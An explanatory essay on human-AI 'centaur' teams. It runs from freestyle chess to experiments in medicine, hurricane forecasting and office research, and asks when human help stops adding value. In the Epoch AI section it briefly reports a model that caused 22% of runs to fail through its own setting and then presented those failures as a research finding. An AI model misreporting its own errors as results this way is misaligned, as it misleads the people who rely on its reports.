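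Other engines soon adopted the idea. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, beat Stockfish 52.5–47.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2020. Later that year, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its fast search. Neural networks made engines better at judging slow, positional advantages, where Kaan had still found flaws in Stockfish.

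By late 2025, Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3644 on one of the main engine lists, against 3148 for Stockfish 1.9.1, a version from the start of the 2010s. That 496-point gap gives the newer version an expected score of about 95%, and it is much larger than the centaurs' lead of about 31 Elo in 2014. In one informal test in November 2025, the newer version beat the older one with one minute for the whole game, while the older one had two hours.

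Top players now need a head start to make a game against an engine interesting. The Spectator describes games in which a version of Leela played the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura without one of its knights. In a position from an engine match in the same article, Stockfish rated White as almost certainly winning, but Leela had found a resource that Stockfish missed. Strong engines can still evaluate the same position very differently, as Cowen expected. But an engine found the resource here, so a person would have helped only by knowing which engine to trust.

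### Correspondence chess

Some of the forum members Cowen had read in 2013 thought that people still helped in correspondence chess. With days for each move, a player has time to let engines run for hours, step forward through promising lines, and go back when two engines disagree.

Draws have also become a problem in correspondence chess, where the great majority of games in the world championship finals of the 2020s have been draws. Kaan, an active correspondence player, wrote in Ozymandias's thread in 2017 that freestyle chess was becoming similar in this respect.

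Kaan said that correspondence players combined several engines with their own knowledge, and that he had used a similar but much faster approach in the second half of the Ultimate Challenge. He would not reveal his methods in detail. Correspondence results cannot show how much this knowledge helps, because almost everyone consults engines and there is no group of engines playing alone to compare them with. A draw may mean that neither player added anything to the engines' play, or that each avoided a mistake the engine would have made.

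Zipproth's exceptions suggest where such mistakes were still possible in 2017, although software was already correcting some of them. Ozymandias described a drawn endgame with six pieces left in which his opponent's Stockfish evaluated one side as ahead by the equivalent of 1.46 pawns. A tablebase, which stores the correct result of every position with so few pieces, would have shown the opponent that it was a draw without the help of a better human partner.

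## What the analogy predicts about work, and what tests show

Chess players could argue about an edge of 31 Elo points because centaurs and engines played under the same rules and somebody counted the results. Few jobs keep score like that. To test Cowen's analogy outside chess, we first need predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For a job in which AI keeps improving, the analogy predicts that:

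- for some years, people working with AI get better results than the AI alone. This fails if the AI overtakes the teams as soon as it overtakes unaided people.
- skill at working with AI pays more than skill at the task. This fails if the best specialists stay on top once everyone has the same AI.
- human help loses its value first where time is short. This fails if people stop being useful in slow work as early as in fast work.
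- the value of human help eventually falls to zero or below. This fails if people go on improving the results of an AI that is far better than they are.

Value here means the human's marginal product, which is the team's score minus the AI's score alone. Many experiments instead compare the team with an unaided person, which doesn't measure marginal product. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right 55% of the time, people with AI advice 69%, and the AI alone 73%, so the advice helped people, but the human's marginal product was −4 points. In a test by the same researchers using photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, a marginal product of +17 points.

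### Branwen's criticism

In a Reddit discussion, a commenter credited Cowen with the idea that people plus machines were the future of work. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov were irresponsible to encourage complacency, since engines were obviously going to keep improving until the human partner became a liability. Branwen estimated that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, and would have been shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued after Deep Blue. For Go, the estimate was a year at most.

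The chess estimate fits the record, which runs from the first freestyle tournament in 2005 to some point between 2014 and 2017. The Go estimate is a guess based on matches between people and programs, because it assumes that a top player could have spotted the program's occasional errors in judging a position.

Someone objected that chess and Go give players limited options and complete information, so they provide little evidence about the whole range of human work. Branwen answered that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess when they liked the result. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the centaurs' wins as evidence about jobs but dismisses their later decline. However, it does not show that other work will follow chess, and Branwen's own warning also depends on that assumption.

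"Complacency" poorly describes what Cowen published. In *Average Is Over*, he predicted stagnant or falling wages for most Americans and asked what room a near-perfect program would leave for human partners. He described the flip point within two months of the book's release. The charge fits Kasparov better, since he still had "no doubt" about human-machine teams in 2017. Branwen did have a point about how people remembered the argument, because the commenter remembered the partnership between people and machines but had apparently forgotten that Cowen expected it to end.

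### Where jobs differ from chess

A chess team's only task is to choose the next move, while most jobs combine many tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He added that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Suppose a lawyer spends half the week drafting documents and half meeting clients. If an AI drafts perfectly and instantly, the lawyer's marginal product in drafting is zero. But the lawyer can serve at most twice as many clients as before, because meetings now fill the week. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), an article in the business school magazine Chicago Booth Review, similarly says that AI may take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

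Chess also has an agreed result, whereas part of the work in an office is deciding what would count as a good one. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his 35-person office did. Furman (2026), *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, treats what such an office should do in future as a different and more important question. His estimate is a judgement rather than a test result, but it shows how a team could remain better than AI alone while most of its members lost their jobs.

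A freestyle player's time cost the team nothing, so any improvement the player made was worth having. But an employer pays wages, and may let a worker go well before the flip point if the worker adds less value than the wage.

Comparative advantage works in the other direction. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) gives the example of Betty, who can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam, who can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up only 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. If both split their time evenly, together they grow 9 carrots and 3.5 bananas. If Adam grows only carrots and Betty spends a tenth of her time on carrots and the rest on bananas, they still grow 9 carrots but get 4.5 bananas.

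If an AI took Betty's place, people could still have useful work even if the AI were better at everything. This depends on the AI's time being scarce. In chess, the AI's time is hardly scarce, since one engine can choose every move in the game. The example also doesn't show whether Adam's carrots would earn him a decent living.

The law can keep people in a job for reasons unrelated to how well they perform. In medicine, regulation and liability rules assume that a human is supervising, and payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, has pointed out that no formal framework exists for accountability when an AI makes a diagnosis (Fortune, 2026).

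Customers may also want a person. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. A hospital might therefore keep its doctors even if they made an AI's diagnoses less accurate, so employment figures alone cannot show whether a profession has passed the flip point.

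### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and her colleagues at MIT collected every experiment they could find that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 results. They combined these using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

On average, the human-AI teams beat unaided humans by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95% range 0.07 to 0.39). Someone who cared only about the measured score would on average have done better using whichever of the two was better alone.

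That average combines two opposite results. The team beat both the humans and the AI by 0.46 where humans were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. The second figure bears on the flip point because it means that people's marginal product was, on average, already negative in tasks where the AI had overtaken them.

Chess engines were already beating the world's best players when ZackS won in 2005, and the team's two amateurs were far weaker than those players. The pattern in the experiments suggests that the amateurs should have made their engines' play worse. The way the team worked may be one reason they didn't. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. ZackS explored lines with several engines and had practised this extensively. Only three of the 106 experiments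 divided a task in advance into parts for the person and parts for the AI. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but with a range from −0.42 to 0.87.

The type of task mattered too. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and there the teams scored 0.27 lower than the better partner working alone. In tasks such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 higher, although the confidence interval included zero. A chess move is also a choice from a fixed set, so the type of task cannot explain why the centaurs did so well.

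The results give little support to the idea that skill with the machine can replace skill at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it, as in the bird experiment. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference. These experiments didn't measure pay, and the AI systems they used are now at least three years old.

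### Doctors and language models

Medical researchers have made a comparison close to the one that freestyle chess allowed. They gave six diagnostic cases to 50 generalist physicians, half of whom could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and half of whom could use conventional resources. They also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone. A separate study did the same with five cases about how to manage a patient's treatment. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported both sets of results in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, where they tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the same cases.

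| Median score | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

Subtracting the medians gives the physicians a marginal product of −16 points in diagnosis and −1 in management. In both studies, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it, so a test against unaided doctors would have favoured the team. Both studies used few cases, and GPT-4 produced only 18 answers in the diagnostic study. We can't tell from either result how well a doctor with long practice using the model would have done.

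The table also cannot show whether a doctor working with o1-preview would score higher than the model alone, because Brodeur and colleagues tested the model only without doctors. In management, it scored 89%, more than twice GPT-4's score.

The study also used 76 real cases from an emergency department in Boston. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each gave a diagnosis at three points in a patient's stay, using only text from the medical record. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. At triage, the first assessment, o1 found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

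The model's lead over the better physician thus fell from about 12 points to 3. This is at most weak evidence that human help loses its value first where time is short. Triage, where the lead was largest, is the most urgent stage, but it is also the stage with the least information, and the physicians were giving second opinions rather than treating patients. A proper test would give the same teams different amounts of time for the same cases, as chess organisers did when they changed the time control.

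In August 2026 the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used such results to argue in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone would probably provide better care than physicians, with or without AI. Their claim covers taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. In the opening paragraphs, reprinted on the Khosla Ventures page *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they also predict that the gap will widen, because AI is improving and relying on it may erode doctors' skills.

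The article applies Cowen's flip point to medicine but reports no new experiment. According to epocrates, its evidence on teams includes the analysis of 106 experiments and GPT-4's score of 92% against 76%. It also cites figures that compare AI with doctors and so do not measure a marginal product, such as a Google system that chose appropriate treatment in 90% of simulated encounters, against 37% for primary care physicians. Almost all the data come from written cases and simulations. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

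Besides the loss of skills, Emanuel and his co-authors point to people's reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, which is strongest among experts. Cowen similarly remarked that very strong chess players were too tempted to override the computer. But in a separate study cited by Fortune, 67% of physicians who had first recommended against treatment changed their minds after AI suggested it. That figure does not measure how many of them were right to change.

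The authors make an exception for radiology, where they expect doctors and AI to do best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Cowen gave reading medical scans as an example of a job that would reach the flip point, but by their account it had not done so by August 2026.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting resembles freestyle chess more closely than most experiments do. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of several computer models and then issue an official forecast. Afterwards, anyone can compare the official forecast and each model's prediction with what the storm did.

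A Google DeepMind model predicted storms' paths best in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, and the official forecast came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A "corrected consensus", which blends the best physics-based models and adjusts for their known biases, came third. Forecasters rely on this consensus more than any other guidance. They therefore improved on their usual tool, but their path forecasts would have been better if they had copied DeepMind's.

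The gap was still there a year later. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model had beaten the official forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30% at five days. The figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. By then the forecasters had a full season's evidence of how good the model was. For storms' strength, the official forecasts and DeepMind's were about equally accurate, and the corrected consensus was the most accurate of all. Cowen expected comparing engines to be the job that lasted longest for people in chess, but here software did it better than the forecasters.

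The forecasters also try to keep the forecast consistent, because officials deciding on an evacuation find it hard to use one that swings back and forth every six hours. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track had a lower average error than the official forecast but jumped around more. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The forecasters' marginal product was negative on path accuracy, but nobody has measured what they added by keeping the forecast steady.

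### Office work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

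The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A person who noticed the mistake could have saved the experiment.

The next month Epoch tested six models again, including newer versions from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard when working alone, although two of them led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

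These results suggest that people can still add plenty to this kind of work, but Epoch did not test teams of people and AI. Scoring an employee's work with the model would show how much of the shortfall in quality a person could make up. The time taken would also matter, since correcting a poor draft can take longer than writing a good one.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to more tasks as models improve. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, people will always look necessary for the tasks that remain.

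### Cowen in 2026

Cowen still expects the gains to go to people who learn to work with the machines, as in freestyle chess, where amateurs who knew the engines beat grandmasters who did not. In a New York talk reported in May (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*), he said the winners would be those best at taking initiative and working out how AI agents operate, including immigrants and workers in developing countries. He said the likely losers were Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners who had spent decades acquiring elite credentials.

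Cowen did not expect mass unemployment, but he thought AI would change most jobs. He expected government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which he put at 40 to 50% of the US economy, to adjust very slowly. Because of these human bottlenecks, he forecast that AI would raise annual growth from 2% to only 2.5%. That would shorten the time the economy takes to double from about 35 years to about 28.

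Cowen's account of who gains has changed since *Average Is Over*. In 2013 he expected most Americans to fall behind. In 2026 he said that life would feel "more normal, maybe happier" for the vast majority of Americans, and that the "egghead class" would lose status. He expected charisma, physical presence and skill with people to be worth more, and said he had moved two-thirds of his time towards things like mentoring and public speaking.

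Lichtenberg's account of the talk does not mention chess. Cowen instead compared AI to the basketball player Victor Wembanyama, whom he also found hard to comprehend. Branwen had remarked earlier that Cowen no longer brought up the chess argument. A report of one talk cannot settle whether he has given it up, but he now recommends charisma and physical presence, which freestyle chess teams did not need.
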